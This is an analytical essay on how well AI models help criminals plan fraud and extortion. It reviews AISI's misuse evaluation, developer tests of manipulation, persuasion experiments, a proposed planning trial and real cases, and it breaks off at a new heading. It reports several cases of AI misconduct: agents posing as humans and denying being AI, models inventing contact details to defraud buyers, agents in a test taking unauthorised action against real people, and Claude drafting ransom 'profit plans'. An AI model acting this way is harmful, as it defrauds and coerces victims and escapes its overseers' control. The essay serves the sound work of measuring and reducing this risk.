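AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* covers romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as a company's boss, usually to get an employee to send money. AISI paired each crime with three fictional kinds of offender: individuals without technical skills, individuals with them, and organised groups. For each pairing, twelve prompts cover the fraud's six stages, from planning to scaling. Police and policy specialists helped make the prompts resemble what real offenders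 would ask.

The researchers gave these prompts to 14 models from five developers. Two were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. The tests varied the settings and wording, for a total of 20,088 evaluations.

A language model graded each response on two six-point scales. One measured usable material, meaning anything an offender could put straight into a fraud attempt. The other measured whether the response gathered information better than a basic web search. A refusal scored 1, and a response about as good as ordinary material online scored 2.

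Most responses scored poorly. On usable material, 88.5% scored 2 or below and 5.6% scored 4 or above. On information, 67.5% scored 2 or below. By the grader's scores, almost a third of the responses gave an offender somewhat better information than a search would, but few contained anything ready to use.

The amount of help depended most on the model. For the two models without safeguards, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or above on usable material, four times the overall rate. Models helped more with innocently worded requests than with openly criminal ones. On the innocently worded requests, the average score for usable material ranged from about 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 3.3 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with its safeguards removed. The type of crime mattered less, though models helped most with CEO impersonation and least with identity theft.

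AISI says the high-scoring responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. If every model had answered the same number of prompts, the two models with safeguards removed would have produced only a little over half of the high scores for usable material, so models with weak safeguards probably produced many of the others. In the comparison of innocently worded requests, Mistral Medium had the highest average score for information, even though its safeguards had not been removed.

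Six of the models can reason at length before they answer. Among these, longer reasoning was associated with more help on both scales. Longer reasoning may produce better plans, but a model may also need little reasoning to refuse, in which case short refusals would explain part of the link. Overall, these six models gave only modest help.

The models gave similar answers whether the person asking was a novice, a skilled individual or part of an organised group. AISI didn't measure what each could have done without the help, so we can't tell whether all three would gain equally.

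### What the scores leave open

A model can score low because it refused to help or because it lacked the ability. The stripped Llama model outscored far more capable ones, almost certainly because it refused less. AISI found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to score higher, and took this as evidence that safeguards matter more than capability. That conclusion is fair for the models as their developers released them, but we can learn little from it about how good a plan a leading model could write if it didn't refuse.

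The 88.5% is also an average over models, but an offender can pick the one that helps him most, so the 22.5% is probably more relevant to him. That figure comes from two fairly small models.

A response can also provide usable material without helping someone plan. One stripped model, asked for backstories for dating profiles, advised the user to be "authentic and honest", but its response still scored 4 for usable material. A backstory may save a scammer time or make him more convincing, but it doesn't improve his decisions.

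The prompts were fixed in advance, but a real offender would follow up a promising answer, complain about a vague one and tell the model how his last victim reacted. Much of strategic planning is making adjustments like these, so fixed prompts leave out the part of a campaign where a good planner might help most. The grader also scored each response separately, which doesn't test whether twelve useful answers would combine into a workable plan.

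The comparison with web search relied on expert judgement, and no one tested it by searching for the same information to see how much they could find. The language model's grades also matched people's grades less closely for information than for usable material, so the 67.5% is the less reliable of the two main results.

No one carried out any of the plans, so we don't know whether a response that scored 5 would have brought in more money than one that scored 2.

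Finally, all 14 models are now more than a year old, and agents have since become far better at long tasks such as freelance projects. AISI also tested only text, though it has been recruiting researchers to build tests of agents and of models that handle other media. Its 2026 result is good evidence that the mainstream models of 2025 gave fraudsters little ready-made help in text, but weak evidence about what a current agent could plan.

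### What developers have tested since

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model before release. Many of these tests measure whether a model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model acts more safely than its predecessor when it is working as an agent and someone asks it to help commit fraud. OpenAI scored how often the model's responses and actions followed the company's safety policies. A model that refused every criminal request would get a perfect score on this kind of test, even if it could plan a crime well.

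Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes something closer to a planning test. Anthropic had a version of the model with less training to refuse run a covert, several-week political campaign on simulated social media. In one scenario the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, inflame divisions between groups. The simulated platforms banned accounts and limited activity, so the model had to adapt its plan to keep the campaign going.

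Anthropic ran each of the two scenarios eight times at the hardest setting. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the series. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

Despite these scores, Anthropic left open whether the model had reached its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. To reach it, a model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to win and exploit people's trust. The scores were at or near the simulation's maximum, so it could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Claude also played the campaign's targets, and real people might respond differently.

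Anthropic's test separates ability from willingness much better than AISI's. Its results suggest that AI models got better at planning deceptive campaigns during 2026. But the score combines planning with writing posts and managing accounts, and Anthropic gave no score for a human team on the same task. Political campaigning also differs from fraud because nobody has to hand over money.

### Why a capable model may not mean more fraud

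Even a perfect test of a model's abilities wouldn't measure whether criminals use it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers too often treat success on a hacking test as direct evidence of danger. Risk depends on what could go wrong, how often it happens and how much harm it does. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong, but provides only part of the information needed to estimate how often it would happen.

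Offenders are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more targets, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it allows people who previously lacked the skill to carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Experiments had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also suggest, citing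 Herley's argument about Nigerian scams, that researchers may have tested the wrong skill, since a scammer may prefer an email that puts sceptical people off.

They then tested three models on 100 technical questions of the kind a hacker might ask an assistant. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly sped up known methods for people who already had some skill. Both they and AISI judged the practical gain to be limited, even though the models AISI tested mostly failed to help and these mostly did. Estimating risk from a test score therefore requires a separate argument about what offenders lack.

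The phishing evidence is more dated than the argument. It ends in 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that adoption may have been slow. It also measures the number of attacks rather than the money lost, and better planning might increase losses per victim without increasing the number of attacks.

There is still a reasonable case for testing capabilities broadly, because nobody can reliably predict which ones criminals will find useful, and a test can give warning before they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that any risk framework will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to decide what to work on first.

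Capability tests can also understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an AI may fail a hacking test at a step that a person could easily have done for it. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Outside groups have reportedly found more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests did, by giving the models better supporting software. The same could happen in fraud tests.

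### A trial of planning itself

None of these tests isolates planning. A trial could do so by keeping the messages and labour the same and changing only who makes the decisions.

Suppose a single executor, who could be a person or a language model, holds all the conversations and writes all the messages. Researchers assign each target at random to one of three groups:

- No planner: the executor gets a goal and no plan.
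- Human planner: the executor follows a plan by an expert, such as an experienced fraud investigator.
- AI planner: the executor follows a plan by the AI under test.

The task can resemble fraud without doing lasting harm. For instance, the researchers could give each participant £20, and the executor could spend a week trying to get them to put it into a worthless investment. The researchers would then explain the deception and let everyone keep £20, even those who had invested it.

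The trial includes the expert's plan partly to check that it can detect the benefit of good planning. If the expert's plan does no better than having no plan, either the task leaves little room for planning or the expert planned badly, and we can't judge the AI's ability from a poor result. If the expert's plan clearly helps and the AI's doesn't, that is evidence that the AI is worse than the expert at planning this task.

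#### Choosing the baseline

An executor without a planner still makes plans, just as a novice swindler does. Comparing the AI with this group shows how much it helps someone who would otherwise improvise. Most offenders have other help, so a fairer baseline would be a fourth group in which the executor has two hours to prepare a plan with web search and an older model. Comparing the AI with the human expert shows whether an experienced gang would gain anything.

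All the plans should have the same format and cover only decisions, such as when to ask, how to respond to doubts and when to stop. If the AI's plan included polished messages, the trial would partly test persuasion. The executor shouldn't know who wrote a plan, because that could affect how faithfully they follow it. The researchers also need to record how faithfully the executor follows each plan, since novices in the Diplomacy experiment accepted only a third of the moves Cicero suggested.

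Planners should be able to revise their plans during the week, using the same daily summary of each conversation. Otherwise the trial would share the main weakness of AISI's fixed prompts. The trial should also use a version of the AI that doesn't refuse, so that a bad plan reflects a lack of skill.

#### People or simulated targets

Researchers can test scams on simulated targets at low cost and without hurting anyone. For *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), researchers generated 18,648 conversations covering ten types of fraud, with language models playing both the scammer and the target. Split into two groups, that many conversations would be enough to detect a rise in compliance from 30% to 32%. But people might not respond the way language models do, and running more simulated conversations wouldn't show whether they would.

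A sensible compromise is to use simulated targets to discard bad plans, then test the rest on people. If the plans that work best in simulation also work best on people, researchers can rely on the simulation more next time.

Human participants must give consent, but those who know they are in a study of scams will be on their guard. Researchers can ask them to agree in advance that someone may mislead them during the study, without saying who or how. This will probably still lower compliance in every group, so the differences between groups would be more reliable than the absolute rates. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, participants should be able to leave at any time, and people who have recently lost money to fraud shouldn't take part.

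Coercion is harder to test than fraud because a threat works by frightening someone, which is the harm the research is meant to prevent. Researchers could have consenting players make threats in a game with small stakes, or use simulated targets in place of extortion victims, but they would learn little from either about people who are truly afraid.

Researchers also need to contain the AI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In a planning trial, the AI can work without internet access or direct contact with participants, and a researcher can read its plan before the executor acts on it. The researchers should also keep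 successful plans private. AISI already shares its prompts and detailed scoring guides only with verified researchers.

#### Choosing the outcome

The simplest outcome to measure is the share of participants who comply by putting the £20 into the fake investment. This works if every plan ends in the same request. If planners can choose how much to ask for, a plan could raise compliance just by asking for £1. The average amount obtained per person contacted would then be a better measure, and it is also closer to what a fraudster cares about.

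Researchers should count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who stop replying. Many trials treat dropouts as missing data, but here a plan has failed if the participant walks away. Recording the executor's hours would also be useful, because a plan that gets slightly more money for three times the work may not be an improvement. Recording when participants became suspicious would show whether a plan failed early or at the final request.

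### How many people a trial would need

Suppose 18% of people comply when the executor has no planner, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30% with an AI's plan. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

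where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.18 and 0.30, this gives 7.84 × 0.3576 ÷ 0.0144, or about 195. Slightly different formulas give slightly different answers, so 200 per group is a reasonable target. The three groups would need 600 people and the fourth would bring the total to 800. By comparison, one recent experiment on how well AI wins people's trust had 22 participants.

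Smaller differences need far larger trials:

| Compliance rates to tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18% and 30% | about 200 |
| 18% and 24% | about 720 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,400 |

These figures assume that each person's response is independent of everyone else's. That assumption would be wrong if all 200 people in a group faced the same plan, because the trial would then compare one AI plan with one expert's plan, and either might be unusually good or bad. Each group needs many plans, from several experts or from separate runs of the AI.

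People who face the same plan will probably respond somewhat alike, so each extra person adds less information. If 20 people face each plan and the correlation between their responses is 0.05, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 390 people and 20 plans. Having an AI write 20 plans costs very little, but finding experts to write another 20 could be the most expensive part of the trial.

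The comparison between AI and expert is also the most likely to need a large sample, since both may plan fairly well. If 30% of people in each group complied in a trial with 200 people per group, the result would still be consistent with either planner being up to nine percentage points better.

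## Testing how well AI wins trust and gets people to act

A plan to ask a victim for money on the seventh day fails if she doesn't trust the person asking by then. A person or an AI system has to carry out the plan by writing the messages, noticing when she hesitates and asking for the money. Experiments on real people can measure how well AI does this. Their results are easy to misread as evidence about planning, though, because an AI can succeed by carrying out someone else's plan well.

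### A week of building trust

Besides interviewing people from scam compounds, Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part of a romance-baiting scam. They asked 22 participants to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was an agent built on the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which posed as a person and denied being an AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

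Participants trusted the AI more than they trusted the human partners, based on an overall score from three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and in how connected participants felt. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could have been due to chance.

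The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. With only 22 participants, that is ten people against four, so the result on compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only three of them did, it would arise about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

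Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. One described it as a very good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive". It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people readily accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. A few suspected it was an AI but believed its denials. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants may have had doubts they didn't mention.

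The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Participants came mainly from a university community, and 10 of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say had nothing to do with the study.
- Participants had agreed to talk every day. A real target can ignore a stranger's messages, and many do.
- The human partners had only six hours' training and took part as one of their normal work duties. Workers in scam compounds may have months of practice, and face violence if they miss their quotas.
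- The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. Some people may simply have found the productivity app more useful.
- Installing a free app costs far less than sending a stranger money.

The experiment's biggest limitation as a test of AI planning is that people did most of the planning. The researchers drew up a seven-day agenda from scam playbooks and victims' chats for both kinds of partner to follow, and decided what each partner would ask for and on which day. Neither partner had to choose whom to pursue, how much to demand or when to give up. The AI made some small decisions, such as whether a silent participant would welcome another message, but the experiment mainly measured how well the partners carried out the plan.

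The result is still worrying because the AI carried out a criminal method at least as well as briefly trained people did, and scam compounds give this work to junior staff. A syndicate that already has an effective method may not need an AI that can devise a better one.

### Single messages and short conversations

Phishing tests are narrower and measure only whether one message gets a response. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. Each volunteer received one to three emails, so about 4.5% of the 268 emails led to a click.

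Heiding and Lermen sent no emails written by people, so we can't tell from their experiment whether AI did better than an ordinary fraudster would have. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. People who click also don't necessarily lose money. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

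*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most, the persuader tried to change someone's view of a UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

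The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to produce, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This worsens the risk of fraud, because a swindler can invent as many claims as he likes.

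However, long messages full of facts would look strange in a romance-baiting scam. The agent in the seven-day experiment aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words and often waited minutes before replying, so it can't have relied on a large volume of arguments. Participants' comments suggest that it won their trust through warmth and attention. Persuading people with facts and winning their trust through warmth are different strengths, and an AI can have both without being good at planning.

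Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by just under 7p and the AI increased it by 21p.

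This test is closer to fraud than a test of changed opinions, because people gave up real money. But they gave it to a well-known charity and could lose at most £1. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which put the human persuaders at a disadvantage that real scammers don't have. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers in his compound mostly pasted scripted dialogue, so an AI's advantage over those workers could be smaller than it was in the test.

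Here, too, people had chosen the strategy. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research. The AI only had to apply it to each person.

The effects also faded. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading wouldn't hinder a rental swindler, who takes the deposit while the victim still believes him. A romance-baiting scammer wants a series of payments and has to keep persuading the victim, so a tireless AI may help most there.

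### Persuasion that stays hidden for weeks

It would be natural to expect eight weeks of hidden persuasion to achieve more than one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found the opposite. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they split the participants into three groups:

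- For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group used the normal chatbot throughout.
- The third group used the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden campaign moved support for a specific basic-income proposal by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The hidden campaign's effect on support could easily be zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a broader measure of attitudes showed a very small effect.

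One reason is that the chatbot rarely got a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the chatbot usually wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

But rarity doesn't explain everything. The third of participants whose habits were predicted to give the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Passing remarks may have little effect no matter how often someone hears them.

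The 1-point result gives little reassurance about a long deception such as a romance-baiting scam. The chatbot had to help with whatever the user wanted and wait for an opening, whereas a romance-baiting scammer chooses the subject and can spend every day building trust. He hides who he is and what he wants, but sooner or later he openly asks the victim to invest, so his scam is more like the open conversation, with weeks of preparation beforehand. The result is more reassuring about criminals who might secretly alter a chatbot that people use for other things, for example to slip in praise for a fake investment.

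The experiment is also evidence against the idea that time alone makes persuasion stronger. Weeks of contact help an offender only if they give him something to use later, such as trust, dependence or information. In Velez and colleagues' data, the hidden campaign seemed to work better on people who already trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.38).

People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but the chatbot had been deliberately restrained. An offender who pushes harder would probably arouse more suspicion, and in a long campaign each push gives the victim another chance to notice. How hard and how early to push is a planning decision, which the chatbot's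 instructions largely settled in advance, as the agenda did in the seven-day experiment.

### Tests of manipulation by developers and others

AI developers have begun to test whether their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind ran the largest of these tests, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people on public policy, investments or health supplements (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

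In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The model then argued for one of the funds, and participants could revise their choice and stake a small bonus on it. The researchers compared two versions of the model against a set of cards that gave one-sided information. They gave both versions the same hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive.

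Both versions of the model worked best in the investment task. People who talked to either one were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the fund it favoured and to stake their bonus. The model did worst on health, where in one comparison it was less effective than the cards. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a low score on one subject in one country is weak evidence that a model would do badly at fraud elsewhere.

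In the policy conversations, the version of the model told to manipulate people used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but there was no clear difference in how often they changed people's minds. People's views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. This may be because such appeals put people off, or because the model used them when someone was already resisting.

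This suggests that an offender can't reliably get more money by applying more pressure. He would gain more from knowing which tactic suits which victim, and when to use it. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test that judgement or compare AI with human persuaders, and they name romance and companionship as subjects for future work.

Other tests use a second AI as the target. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has just received an imaginary $100. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much it gives. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) describes this test and then tries a more realistic crime, in which a seller offers free furniture online and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. Ten models each played both roles, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

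Squire designed the test to find out whether models would run a scam, not how well they could plan one. The seller's instructions set the price and said to ask for half the fee now and half on delivery if the buyer objected. Buyers who disliked paying in advance almost always paid after this offer. In these conversations, the model overcame resistance with a tactic Squire had given it.

The most guarded buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person. The instructions contained none, so some models made it up. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. Responding to a victim's doubts without a script is part of planning, but this was an easy case because the buyers' instructions said that a phone number could reassure them, whereas real people might call the number.

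A longer simulation had a lower success rate. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), researchers put 19 models through a fictional romance scam an average of ten times each. The agent emailed a request for a bank transfer in 21 of the 190 runs, all involving open-weight models. As in AISI's evaluation, the low success rate may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. An agent that requests a transfer also may not receive one.

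### Telling planning apart from charm, patience and availability

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that persuasion doesn't always require planning. In its experiment, people and OpenAI's o3 played a game in which the persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, on things such as safety or the speed of development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, including four that the target doesn't know.

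Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C, and would prefer B if it learned everything. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not the others. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal, which depends on what the target already knows and wants.

The persuader could see all this from the start in one version of the game, but had to find out by asking in the other. Moore and colleagues first used a simple program as the target. It answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to, so charm had no effect.

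o3 did very well at persuading the program when it could see the program's information and preferences. When it had to find these out, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both versions. Moore and colleagues concluded that o3 had trouble planning over several steps, which here meant asking the right questions and then using the answers. Yet when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, and clearly so when it could see what the target knew and wanted.

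An AI can therefore be better than people at persuading someone but worse at planning how to persuade them. This finding applies to one model from 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions before they argue. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 46% in the seven-day experiment, or the donations to Save the Children, as a measure of planning.

A repeat of the seven-day experiment could separate the possible explanations by removing the AI's other advantages one at a time.

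**Availability.** The AI could keep the same hours as the human partner and send no more messages. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they slowed their AI and shortened its replies, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. If the AI's lead in trust also disappeared under these limits, the lead probably came from the AI being available more often.

**Patience.** A person keeping up several conversations may become curt or forget to ask how someone's interview went. The researchers could give each human partner only one participant and good notes. If people then did as well as the AI, its advantage probably came from not getting tired or bored. That would still matter to a criminal, but he could get the same benefit by giving his workers fewer victims.

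To control for charm, the same language model could rewrite the human partner's and the AI's messages in the same friendly style before participants saw them. The human and the AI would still decide what to say and when, but neither would gain from warmer wording. This wouldn't remove charm completely, because warmth also comes from choosing to ask about someone's day.

**Planning.** The experiment would also need decisions that reward foresight, which a fixed agenda mostly removes. Partners could choose which of several apps to recommend and on which day. Participants would have different reasons for wanting an app, which partners could learn only by asking. A good planner would learn something on the second day and use it on the sixth. The researchers could give some partners a short profile of the participant at the start. If the profile greatly improved the AI's results but barely changed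 the human partners', the AI was probably poor at finding out such information for itself, as o3 was.

That weakness would protect some victims more than others. A scammer who opens with a "wrong number" text knows almost nothing about the person who replies and has to learn what she wants by talking to her. An extortion group that has stolen a company's files may already know its finances, its insurance cover and what it most wants to keep private. The group could give a model like o3 much of the information that the model failed to get by asking.

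## Judging what AI contributed to real crimes

After a real crime, investigators have to work out whether the offender or the AI made the plan from what the offender left behind, such as chat logs, ransom notes or an unprotected server. Researchers running an experiment already know, because they either wrote the plan or told the AI to write it. The amount of text a model wrote doesn't show how much it decided, since it may have written every message in a fraud without making any decisions, or written only a single page that picked the victim.

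### Six questions to ask about a case

1. Who chose the targets?
2. Who chose the approach, meaning the story or threat and the order of the steps?
3. Who set the demand?
4. Who decided the timing, including when to ask and when to stop?
5. Who carried out these decisions?
6. What could the offender have done without AI?

The first four questions are about planning. The fifth covers labour, persuasion and technical work, and the sixth sets the baseline.

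Planning decisions often can't be credited simply to the AI or to a person. A person may have made the decision months earlier and put it in a playbook that the AI follows, or may have approved the AI's suggestion. The AI may also have only written down what a person had already decided. Suppose the police find a list on the rental swindler's computer, written by a language model, with a deposit next to each enquirer's name. The model did clerical work if he typed in the amounts and asked for a tidy table, but it did planning if he pasted in the enquirers' messages and asked how much each person would pay. The list would look the same either way, so the police could tell which happened only from his prompts.

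If there is no evidence about who made a decision, the answer should stay "unknown". A successful crime doesn't prove that there was a clever plan, because the victim may have been careless or the offender lucky. Proof that an AI set a ransom also doesn't show that it chose the amount well.

### Seventeen organisations and their "profit plans"

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case of AI planning in extortion. One offender used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. He may have attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

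The choice of targets depended largely on chance. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, and the offender pursued what it found. He had also given it a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods and how to rank targets. According to Anthropic, Claude decided within those limits how to get into each network, which data to take and how to frame the threat.

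Claude also analysed the stolen financial records to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours and threatened penalties that grew with delay. For each victim, Claude drafted a "profit plan" that compared extorting the organisation, selling the data, extorting individuals named in it, and combining these approaches. Anthropic published a simulated example for an organisation with wealthy donors. It includes an estimate of the chance of success and a recommendation to start with the organisation itself.

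This is strategic planning as defined here because Claude compared courses of action partly by how the victim was likely to respond. It is much less clear whether the planning was good. Ransomware groups were already searching stolen files for financial statements and insurance policies, and short deadlines are an old tactic. An experienced gang might have gained little except time, but a person working alone probably gained much more, since he would have struggled to read the accounts of 17 organisations in a month and work out which regulations each feared breaking.

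NBC News, quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), reported that it was unclear how many victims had paid or how much the hacker had made. Claude may also have based its figures on what an organisation could afford, whereas the ransom-pricing model depends on what the organisation would be willing to pay.

Even a full list of payments might not show whether the plans were any good. Suppose an ordinary extortionist gets money from 15% of his victims, the recent payment rate among Coveware's clients. Out of 17 victims, he would expect two or three to pay, but about one time in ten, five or more would pay by chance.

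### Hacking by agents in 2026

The offenders in Anthropic's 2026 cases relied on agents even more heavily, but mostly to plan attacks on computers. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers. He also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

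These offenders often gave an agent a broad goal and let it work out the steps, sometimes when they didn't understand the victim's systems themselves. The agents therefore made many technical decisions, but Anthropic doesn't credit Claude with setting the ransoms or running the negotiations. The offenders stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company into paying, a familiar tactic among extortionists. One affiliate claimed a more inventive scheme, saying he had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Nothing in the published account suggests the idea came from an AI.

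In the autumn of 2026, security researchers described several lone operators whose agents had attacked large numbers of companies. One, a Chinese-speaking hacker, aimed agents at more than 1,200 online shops in four countries and hit over 100 companies. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) put the cost at about $50 in model fees per successful break-in. Some of these break-ins may have yielded little. The tractor maker John Deere said it had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the site he entered held no such information.

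Another operator stole much more. His agents carried out over 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit-card records, according to *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost of the attacks at about $25 per target. *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (SOCRadar, 2026) reports a case from November in which 737,793 cards were stolen from three payment processors.

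A card thief of this kind doesn't have to talk to the cardholder, win her trust, choose when to ask for money or judge how much she would pay. These cases are therefore strong evidence that hacking has become easier, but almost no evidence about whether AI helps criminals plan how to deceive or pressure a victim.

A break-in reported in July 2026 led to an extortion attempt. According to ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), one attacker using AI took 72 hours to do what would normally take a single person several weeks. Few accounts of AI crime include a baseline for comparison, but this baseline covers only the break-in, not the extortion.

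An offender who can break into a company may still not know how to profit from it. TechRadar describes a novice who breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The company whose server he was using noticed the activity and passed his files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The researchers found no sign that he had sold any data or extorted anyone. Logs like these are the best evidence for answering the six questions, because they contain both the offender's prompts and the model's reasoning.

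### Sexual extortion of individuals

In sexual extortion, an offender threatens to share intimate images of someone unless the victim pays or sends more images. Public evidence of AI's role mostly concerns the images. In June 2023 the FBI warned that offenders were turning ordinary photos and videos, often from social media, into fake sexual ones and using them for blackmail.

A tool that fakes images provides technical help, but it also changes the offender's plan. He used to need a real image, and often had to gain the victim's trust to get it. With a fake, he can skip that stage and threaten anyone whose photo is public. He still has to choose the victim, the demand and the deadline, and there is very little public evidence that offenders have handed those decisions to an AI.

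Criminals could be using AI to plan fraud and coercion without being detected, because many victims are too ashamed to report the crime. The closest documented example is probably a 2025 extortion case in which Claude's plans included threatening individuals whose data the offender had stolen.

### A dating-app network with no need for timing

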